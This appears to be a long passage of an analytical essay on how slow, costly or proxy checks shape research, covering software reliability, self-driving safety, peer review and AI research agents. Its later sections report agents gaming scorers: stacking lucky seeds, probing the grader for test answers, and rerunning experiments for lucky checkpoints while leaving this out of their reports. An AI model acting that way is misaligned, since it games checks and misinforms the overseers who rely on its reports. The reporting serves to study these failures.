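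Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared methods at different scales. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the innovations they tested accounted for a factor of less than 10. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly easy target loss and 29 times less to reach a harder one. By extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, they could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch to transformers and a better way of dividing compute between model size and training text made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

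The small test underestimates the transformer's value but still shows that it is the better choice, and a researcher who saw a 7.9-fold saving would hardly have discarded it. The rule for dividing compute is a better example of Josephson's problem, because the old and new rules give similar results over the range in which researchers tested the old one and diverge only at larger sizes. Small models were also part of the reason the old rule was wrong.

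The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and a small error in the measured trend would change the totals considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also note that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap.

Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and points to the steady pace of progress discussed in the section on cost. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading labs now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is probably enough to spot a compute-dependent advance. Josephson thus concedes much of Davidson's point, since both agree that a proxy can work and differ mainly on how large it has to be. The required size matters most to researchers who can't afford medium-sized experiments.

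### Stored data in place of live users

Companies that run recommendation systems face a similar choice even when they can afford full-size models. They care about how people respond, and finding out requires a live experiment. The quicker check is an *offline metric*, which scores a model's predictions against records of users' past behavior.

*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes AI agents at Meta that improve a model for ranking search suggestions. An agent proposes a change and writes the code, 64 GPUs train the new model, and the agent keeps the change if the offline metric improves enough. The median experiment took 3.5 hours.

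The first version of the system used a metric for how well the model predicted clicks. This metric overweighted easy cases, where people were obviously going straight to a particular destination, and improvements in it did not reliably help live users. The team replaced it with a prediction error weighted 30% on clicks and 70% on what people did afterwards. They chose these weights because better predictions of later actions had correlated with better results in earlier live experiments.

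To allow for noise, the agents also retrained an unchanged model in each round, and a new model had to beat it by at least 0.0005. The team based this threshold on the average difference between repeated runs of the unchanged model. If the noise is normally distributed, a useless change would pass about one time in five. In 31 days the agents tested 1,097 changes and accepted 325. If every change had been useless, they would still have accepted about 230. As in Red Hat's run of autoresearch, many individual acceptances may be wrong, but the total improvement of 0.0224, about 45 times the threshold, is too large to be noise. Li and colleagues describe the 325 acceptances as search decisions, not confirmed improvements.

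The final model then ran in a live experiment for more than a week. People who used it made 0.23% more searches, with a margin of error of 0.15 percentage points, so the offline gain was at least partly real. The suggestions also took longer to appear on screen. The offline metric didn't include this delay, so the agents had no reason to avoid it.

Testing each of the 1,097 changes live, one per week, would have taken 21 years. It also wouldn't have worked, because a change responsible for a hundredth of the final gain would have raised searches by 0.0023%, and detecting that would have taken thousands of times as much data as the live experiment collected. So using the offline metric meant giving up accuracy for lower noise as well as for speed. The campaign still used about 360,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $1.1 million at the H100 price used earlier.

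### How optimisation weakens a proxy

A proxy becomes less informative as a search narrows to high-scoring candidates, even if the proxy itself doesn't change. Suppose proxy scores and true quality have a correlation of 0.5 across all candidates. Among the top 1% by proxy score, the scores are close together while true quality still varies widely, so the correlation is only about 0.18. A team that uses the proxy to choose between these finalists can end up choosing almost at random.

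In the normal model, further selection does no harm, because r × E[max of N] never falls as N grows. Real searches can do harm, because they create new candidates and may find ones that score well for the wrong reasons. Meta's agents compared all their models on the same fixed sets of examples, so some of the later gains may have come from quirks of those examples.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how this happens with reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. To know the true score throughout, the researchers let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained a proxy to imitate it and then optimised language models against the proxy. When they generated n answers and picked the one with the best proxy score, the gold score followed

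d(α − βd),

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally produce, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls while the proxy score keeps improving. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this second phase overoptimisation, and notes that later work found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model.

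### Checking against the real outcome

An occasional check of the real outcome can show when the peak has passed, which the proxy score alone can't, and the team can then return to an earlier version. Li and colleagues describe a YouTube system with this structure, in which a fast loop tests changes offline and a slower one tests selected models on live users.

If the real outcome has got worse, the team has to find the cause among all the changes made since the last check. If one of 32 changes caused a clear drop, the team can find it in five more checks by halving the set of possible causes each time. The search is harder if several changes each do a little harm. Checking more often leaves fewer changes to search through but uses up some of the time and money that the proxy saved.

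Real outcomes can also improve the proxy, as they did when Meta's team changed its metric. But estimating r takes many comparisons between proxy and outcome. If ten live experiments show a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.86, so the proxy could be excellent or useless. A hundred experiments would narrow the interval to 0.34 to 0.63, but at one a week they would take almost two years.

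## When a slow or expensive outcome works like a judgment

A team that needs a hundred live experiments to learn how good its proxy is will usually have to choose what to launch long before the last one ends. Many full checks run into the same difficulty. Suppose a check takes n runs, each of which costs c and lasts L, and the team has w machines that can each do one run at a time. The check then costs

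n × c

and takes

L × ⌈n/w⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. If the cost is more than the budget, or the time runs past the decision deadline, people have to decide from their prior opinions and whatever proxies they have. A measurement could settle the claim in principle, but it plays no part in the decision. In that sense a slow or expensive outcome works almost like a judgment.

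The $2 million comparison of training methods, with 27 runs of each at 12.4 billion parameters, is expensive but not especially slow. A run takes about 13 hours on 1,000 chips, so a lab with four such clusters could finish all 54 runs in 14 rounds, or just under eight days. Time was the bigger obstacle in the Spanish diet trial, whose participants needed years to develop diabetes or avoid it. A health ministry that had to publish advice within a year could not have met its deadline by paying for more clinics, because no value of w is large enough when L is longer than the deadline.

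### What six runs can change

A lab that can't afford 54 runs may still be able to afford six. Bayes' rule shows how much it would learn:

odds after the runs = odds before the runs × likelihood ratio.

The odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

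Suppose the new method either lowers the loss by Δ = 0.001 or makes no difference, and the loss varies between seeds with the nanoGPT speedrun's standard deviation, σ = 0.0013. If n runs of each method show an average improvement of d, the likelihood ratio is

exp[nΔ(d − Δ/2) / (2σ²)].

The table covers a sceptic, who initially gives the method a 20% chance of working, and an optimist, who initially gives it an 80% chance. It assumes that the observed improvement is 0.001, a typical result if the method works.

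| Runs of each method | Cost | Likelihood ratio | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | $76,000 | 1.2 | 22% | 82% |
| 3 | $228,000 | 1.6 | 28% | 86% |
| 10 | $760,000 | 4.4 | 52% | 95% |
| 27 | $2.1 million | 54 | 93% | 99.5% |

After six runs the two still disagree almost as much as they did at the start. If each would adopt the method at any probability above 50%, the sceptic still rejects it and the optimist still adopts it. Different results could have changed that, but by their own estimates each had only about a 5% chance of seeing six runs that would move them across 50%. The lab would therefore spend $228,000 on a measurement that probably wouldn't change the decision it would have made from opinion alone.

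### The rule of three

Engineers who build very reliable systems have argued about this problem for decades. The outcome they need to measure is a failure that should almost never happen, so they have to wait a very long time to learn how often it does.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, find the value at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

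(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, at least 95% of such tests would have shown a failure. By the same rule, showing that a system fails less than once in a million hours takes about three million hours of testing without a failure. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

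The figures for aircraft are much larger. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers software that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it fails on average once every ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take an average of 1.1 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies, though budgets rarely cover more than ten.

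The requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many systems that could fail this way.

### Why shortcuts don't close the gap

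Software usually fails less often as programmers find and fix its faults, so they could try to extrapolate the improvement instead of waiting for it. Butler and Finelli did this for a program from an earlier experiment. Its failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over the first six fixes. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

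Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command-and-control system in which almost twelve times as much testing raised the average time to failure less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

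Redundancy looks more promising. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion. Testers could then measure each version's failure rate and use those rates to calculate the system's.

But the calculation depends on independence, and programmers make similar mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others. A test that finds no joint failures is also weak evidence that they are rare enough. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, the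 system would be hundreds of times less reliable than the independence calculation implies, yet a century of testing would probably reveal none.

The one exception is a system that receives inputs rarely, such as once a day. It has few chances to fail on any flight or shift, and testers may be able to run its inputs much faster than they arrive in use. At a tenth of a second per input, the average wait for a failure falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli think faster testing rarely helps with systems that control machinery, such as flight controls, which take about ten inputs a second and can't easily be run faster in a test.

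### How much belief a perfect test supports

Littlewood and Strigini approached the same problem with Bayes' rule. They assume that the tester starts out ignorant of the failure rate, in the sense that all rates are equally plausible. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a system that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of lasting a million more hours is about one in a thousand.

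An engineer with good reasons for confidence would not start from ignorance, so Littlewood and Strigini asked how confident someone must already be to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In their most favourable example, the engineer must already put that chance at 46%. The test adds four percentage points, and the rest comes from the engineer's earlier opinion, as it did with the optimist and the six training runs.

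That opinion could rest on the development method's record. If the engineer knew nothing about the method beforehand and it has produced reliable systems in all n attempts, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in a row give 92%, which is far from near-certainty. Few methods have even ten verifiable successes, because verifying each one would require the same impossibly long test.

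### Driving to a conclusion

For self-driving cars, each mile driven counts as a trial. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive before their death rate could be compared with that figure. Their time estimates assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

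| What the test would show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) |
| The cars' rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) |
| A rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. All the tests assume that this rate is known exactly and doesn't change, although it was 1.73 in 1994.

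*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the estimates in the billions use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters less for the last row, because cars 20% safer than people would still have about 99 deaths in 11 billion miles, and the normal distribution works well at that number. The objection is stronger if the cars are much safer than people, because there would be few deaths, but a difference that large is also much easier to detect.

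Later data partly support this. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Its cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 expected from its benchmark for human drivers in the same places. When it had data to March 2026, Waymo wrote that its cars had not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

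So the outcome for serious injuries did arrive, but only after Waymo had put the cars on the road. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and their colleagues at Waymo acknowledge that a new safety technology has no road record when it first goes into service, so its developers have to rely on tests. For example, Waymo re-created fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulation results are a proxy, and nobody could know in 2016 how well such proxies would predict serious injuries in five cities.

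### What certifiers rely on

Certifiers of aircraft software have largely stopped asking for a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote the civil aviation standard of the time, which gives no numerical targets for software errors because the available methods of estimating them aren't trustworthy enough. Instead, it sets out good practice for developing, testing and documenting the software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, for the same reason. It also notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that very high reliability is extremely hard to demonstrate this way.

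Another approach is the *safety case*, a written argument that connects specific claims about a system to evidence for them. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) similarly recommends that developers first state exactly what they claim and under what conditions. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether new software is ready, and describes its crash data as a later check on that decision. The evidence in a safety case can include many measured outcomes, but someone still has to read it and decide whether it is enough. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgment to remain important because much of the uncertainty comes from what people don't know about the system.

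Under the British nuclear regulators' guidance that Littlewood and Strigini describe, nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, testers can support that figure with about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the plant needs more protection, its designers have to add a separate safety system rather than rely more on the software. This raises the question of independence again, because two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands fail together once in 100 million only if their failures are unrelated.

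Littlewood and Strigini objected to the aviation approach, in which regulators require an extremely low failure rate and then accept evidence that can't establish it. Some engineers have replied that the standard was right because nobody can demonstrate such a rate. Others reject probabilities for design faults altogether. Ashmore (2014) takes a middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He shows that software reliability can be measured in at least one useful case, and worries that developers who merely follow a standard will miss chances to measure it.

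Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stress that they never set a fixed limit, and cheaper computers had since made much longer simulated tests possible. But when a test covers billions of cases, the main source of doubt shifts from noise to bias. For example, the simulator may not resemble the real world, or the program that marks each answer right or wrong may make mistakes.

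### Judgment that gets no practice

When decisions depend on judgment, slow outcomes also make that judgment worse. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of expert intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and others who seemed to get difficult decisions right at a glance. Though they had been on opposite sides of the debate about expert intuition, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough chance to learn them through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

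Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it, and they soon learn from the test whether they were right. People who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts do badly, mostly because the cues are too weak. In both cases, an expert's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

Even when an outcome follows regular patterns, it can come too slowly for anyone to learn them. Diet may affect diabetes in a regular way, but a researcher who learns only from trials with 6.6 years of follow-up will see about six results in a 40-year career. The agent in Karpathy's autoresearch program can get 480 results in two days.

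Quick feedback can also teach the wrong lesson if it is biased. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he probably infected many of them himself. Researchers who train their intuition on a proxy face a milder version of this problem.

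One remedy is to practise on old cases. Looking up the result of a six-year trial takes a minute, so someone could read the plans of a hundred finished trials, predict each result and check the answer immediately. This works as long as new cases resemble the old ones and someone has kept records, which often nobody has. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers had used formal proof on critical software for years without recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Engineers could have used such records to learn how far to trust a proof.

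### What a late result can still do

The comparison with judgment works well until the result comes in. It then weakens, because people can use the result in ways that have no equivalent when they have only opinions.

A lab can use slow outcomes to score the people who predicted them. After the six training runs, the sceptic gave the new method a 28% chance of working and the optimist gave it 86%. Suppose that such runs become cheap a few years later, and a full comparison shows that the method works. A common score is the squared gap between the prediction and the result, where the result is 1 for true and 0 for false, and a lower score is better. The sceptic gets 0.52 and the optimist gets 0.02. One claim proves little, since unlikely things do happen, but after 50 claims the lab would have a fair idea of whose opinion deserves more weight. It could then make better decisions before the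 next deadline, even though outcomes would still be slow.

Late results can also end an argument. Whether Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers was a matter of opinion in 2016, but there is now a lot of data on it. Waymo did much of the comparison itself and had to make choices, such as how to correct for injury crashes that people never report to the police. But US regulators require the underlying crash reports, which are public. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, also found fewer crashes, although Waymo lists it among its research partners.

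Decisions that people can still reverse benefit most. Carmakers first sold cars with airbags in the early 1970s, and some early designs endangered people who sat too close or in an unusual position. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate of 320 deaths from airbag deployments in the US up to 2009, against more than 50,000 lives saved by 2017. Engineers changed the designs using crash records, which deliberation alone could not have produced.

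The prospect of a later check also affects what people claim. If the penalty for exposure is ten times the gain from exaggerating, a researcher who exaggerates loses on average whenever the chance of exposure is above 10%. Delay weakens this deterrent. Someone who discounts the future by 10% a year cares only a little more than half as much about a penalty six years away, so the chance of exposure has to be above about 18% to deter them. Even when the deterrent is weak, a measured outcome differs from a reader's judgment because persuasive writing can sway the reader but has no effect on a measured loss or a count of injuries.

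All four uses depend on someone acting and then collecting the result. A car that regulators keep off the road never builds up a crash record. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that the cars' software improves with driving experience, which small test fleets gather slowly. A regulator who waits for proof before allowing a larger fleet therefore delays both the proof and the improvement. Kalra and Paddock favour rules that change as evidence comes in, along with pilot projects, which let regulators see some of the outcome at a smaller risk.

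### Two committees and the same papers

Judgment can also be slow and take a lot of work. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes about four months to review its submissions, and thousands of researchers do the reviewing unpaid.

The results are noisy as well. In 2014 the conference's programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two independent committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. Two committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on roughly 35%. In both years, rerunning the review would have changed about half the list of accepted papers.

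In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence attribute half the variation in the 2014 reviewers' scores to subjective differences between reviewers. If these differences are independent, averaging the scores of m reviewers would reduce that share to 1/(m + 1), which is 25% for three reviewers and 10% for nine. Nine reviewers working four hours each at $100 an hour would cost $3,600, compared with $2 million for 54 training runs.

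But the extra money buys a more precise measurement of what reviewers think, and their shared opinion may be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence tested this seven years later by comparing the original scores with each paper's citation count. Rejected papers with higher scores had received more citations, but there was no correlation among accepted papers. The reviewers could recognise weak papers, but could not tell which of the good ones would matter. Citations are only a proxy for a paper's value, and they came too late to help the 2014 committees, but they made it possible to check the reviewers' scores against something other than more reviewers' opinions.

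### How late is too late

A slow outcome is most like a judgment when someone has to make a single decision, can't undo it, and will get the result only afterwards. A trial that ends in six years doesn't help a patient choosing a treatment this year. The comparison fits much less well for an institution that makes many similar decisions, keeps a record of what its experts predicted, and can change course, because each late result improves the judgment behind its next decision.

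Some outcomes are so rare that even an institution sees too few of them to learn much. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in 30 years. By the rule of three, a perfect record would show only that catastrophic failures happen less than about three times in 100 million hours, which is 30 times weaker than the requirement. A catastrophic failure could still prove the certifiers wrong, but without one, engineers would retire the fleet not knowing whether the software had met the requirement. The same arithmetic applies to very rare failures in AI models.

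## Capabilities and alignment projects compared

Rare failures are slow and expensive to measure, whereas a capabilities researcher can measure a loss in minutes. This might explain why alignment research iterates more slowly than capabilities research. But some alignment questions can be checked quickly and cheaply, while checks on some capabilities questions are slow or uncertain.

These exceptions allow a rough test. If the speed and cost of checks drive progress, AI agents should do well on alignment problems that can be scored with a short training run, and badly on capabilities problems whose checks are slow or expensive. If the subject matters more, alignment work should lag even when its checks are fast. The nanoGPT speedrun is an example of capabilities work with a fast check, and agents passed a human record there with runs of about 1.4 H200-hours each.

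### A weak teacher and a strong student

Future AI systems may be more capable than the people who supervise them. Researchers study this problem through *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a small model stands in for the people. The small model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model learns from those labels. The aim is to make the larger model perform better than the small one.

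In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. (Jiaxin Wen, who led this work, is a different person from the Wen in the optimizer comparison.) The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The models' main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer.

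The score was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the bad labels. If the teacher scores 65% and the ceiling is 85%, a student at 75% has a PGR of 0.5.

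Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. Each training run took less than two hours. At two hours a run, 800 hours is enough for about 400 runs at $45 each.

The comparison favours the agents, because the two researchers only tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. Still, the agents made fast progress on an alignment problem. They progressed faster when each was told to start from a different research direction. Otherwise, they soon converged on a few ideas.

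### What a fast score allowed

The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, and some exploited this. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Selecting lucky results also inflates the best of many speedrun attempts, but here the luck could build up from one generation to the next.

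Dividing by the gap also magnifies noise. With the 20-point gap in the example, a one-point change in accuracy changes PGR by 0.05. If accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 seeds would gain about 0.09 PGR by luck. That is large enough to matter but far too small to explain the difference between 0.23 and 0.97.

Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing the prediction for a single test example, resubmitting, and seeing whether the PGR rose. Wen and colleagues had not anticipated any of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours, which would have removed most of the benefit of a fast check.

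The researchers therefore tested two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data, without letting the agents change the methods. Both worked on maths problems, but only the best one also worked on coding problems.

A trial on a production model was less encouraging. The researchers chose a method that had a PGR of 0.78. It estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right and trains the student on corrected labels. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the method improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. It needs the larger model to lean towards the better answer already, and the model's leanings on the production data were too weak. The researchers tried only one way of asking the model and suspect that others could have drawn out stronger leanings.

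If 0.5 points is about one standard deviation, then by the sample-size rule, detecting a gain of that size takes 16 production runs of each method. So the trial can't show whether there is a small improvement or none, but it does rule out a success like the one on the small models.

### Ten failures, thirty minutes per run

Weak-to-strong supervision is only an analogy for a future problem. In August 2026 Anthropic published a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. It covers ten failures that current models already show, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods for models of 2 to 7 billion parameters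 and tested each method with about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed, and then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 43%, whereas the ordinary average would be 63%. A method that failed to improve on any one benchmark would score zero, so the agents had to improve on all of them.

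According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the researchers let agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so the variety of checks mattered as well as their speed.

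The side effects are harder to judge. The researchers rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of three capability tests fell entirely below the original model's. The instruction-following test had 200 prompts. At 70% accuracy, each interval extends about 6.4 points either way, so a drop of up to 12.7 points can pass. Scores on this test fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues point out that each drop is within its confidence interval. But if the methods had no effect and the results were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in 1,000. The methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

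### Researchers who couldn't iterate

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours, but none could see results and revise their ideas. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which took 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison. At an average rate of 150 methods in 48 hours, the five agents would have tried about 20 in 6.4 hours. The researchers had proposed about four ideas per failure, with no feedback. Even if both groups' ideas were equally good on average and equally varied, the best of 20 would usually beat the best of four. The agents' final score was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

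On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%. But the 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all the human ideas. When Anthropic compares the best agent method with the best human idea, the agents' method is only 20% better.

The study provides little evidence about whether the agents have better ideas than people, and more about the value of cheap feedback. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees. Each method costs roughly $8 in model fees and GPU time for training, excluding evaluation. At the study's rate of $150 an hour, eight hours of a researcher's time costs $1,200, enough to try 150 of the agents' methods.

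Human guidance didn't help the agents either. Thirty searches that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. When results are this easy to check, a good starting point may matter less because the agents soon find one themselves.

### Sixty hours on an early Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues also tried a setting closer to real development. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The checkpoint had received some alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method, and it had to reduce all ten failures without making any of them significantly worse.

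In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 training examples, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The 65% probably includes some luck, because it is the highest of many scores on the same audit used to choose the best solution.

The score came from Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents difficult situations for another and a model then grades the behaviour. The check therefore rests on a model's judgment, yet Sonnet 5 could improve against it almost as if it were a loss. A fast judgment can support hill-climbing, but the score can't reveal a failure the judge doesn't recognise.

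Anthropic lists other limits. Some failures are too new or too rare to have benchmarks, and the capability tests cover only a few skills. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Two papers graded by their authors

Some things an agent needs to know take longer than half an hour to measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two human-written papers that had not yet been published. The agents had to write their own papers, and one of each original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's version as a conference submission. The paper calls this a *shadow evaluation*.

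One question was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The other was how *personas*, the characters that language models adopt, are structured and controlled. The persona study came partly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and is arguably closer to alignment than to capabilities, so the pair is an imperfect example of capabilities research.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model fees and a separate GPU budget. The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the tabular-data paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected.

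The human check was slow and expensive compared with the project. The agents spent $1,522 on the persona paper and $1,304 on the other, including model fees and GPUs. In-depth grading takes an expert days. Two eight-hour days at $150 an hour would cost $2,400, more than the agents spent on either paper. Reviewing 150 drafts this way, the same as the number of methods tried for one alignment failure, would take one expert 300 working days and cost $360,000.

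Slow human review explains only part of what went wrong. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after experiments too small to detect a moderate effect. They could have paid for better tests, since both left more than half of their budget for model fees unspent. The persona agent also settled on a method after five hours of exploration, although it had planned 42.

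The agents could also check their work quickly with AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewer, which saw only the finished draft, found many of the faults that the human experts later found. It gave the tabular-data paper 4 out of 10 in each of ten rounds, so the agent could not tell from the score whether a draft had improved. The written comments should have been more useful, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A quick check helps only if its result distinguishes better work from worse or the researcher can act on the explanation.

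A second trial on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, failed in much the same way. The trials covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of the work at leading labs is open-ended research rather than improving a fixed score.

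### Matching a method the agents hadn't seen

Epoch AI's test had a numerical outcome. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) had recently published. Reinforcement learning usually gives a model one number per attempt. SDPO also lets the model learn from text that explains a failure, such as an error message.

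GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $8,900 at the H100 price used earlier, and had to beat a strong existing method. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but only 15% at equal training time because it slowed training. Fable 5's technique gave no real improvement.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get lucky scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol did not report its own. People therefore had to read the work to find out what the scores meant. Even an outcome-grounded check can need expert labour before anyone can trust its result.

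The budget was about half of what the nine weak-to-strong agents used in total, but a GPU-hour produces fewer results when each run is long. Three thousand GPU-hours is enough for more than 2,100 speedrun runs, but only 60 runs of 50 GPU-hours each. With only 60 runs, an agent can't both explore widely and repeat its experiments to average out noise.

Long runs are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training had less to discover by experiment, but their execution was still too weak to match its results. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

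### Sorting the results

The table compares these projects by subject and type of check. Some costs are estimated from the hourly rates above and leave out most of the expert time needed to check for cheating.

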